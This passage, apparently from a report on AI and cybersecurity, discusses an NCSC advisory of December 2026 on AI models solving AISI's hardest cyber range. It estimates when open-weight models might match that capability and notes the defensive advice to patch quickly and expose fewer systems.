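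The period restarts with each advance in closed models. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range, in which the designers had planted no flaw, and that the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours. If open-weight models took four to seven months to match this advance, anyone could download a model with the same skill by about the middle of 2027. Past lags are a poor guide to future ones, though, and open-weight models have been slower to catch up on long attacks.
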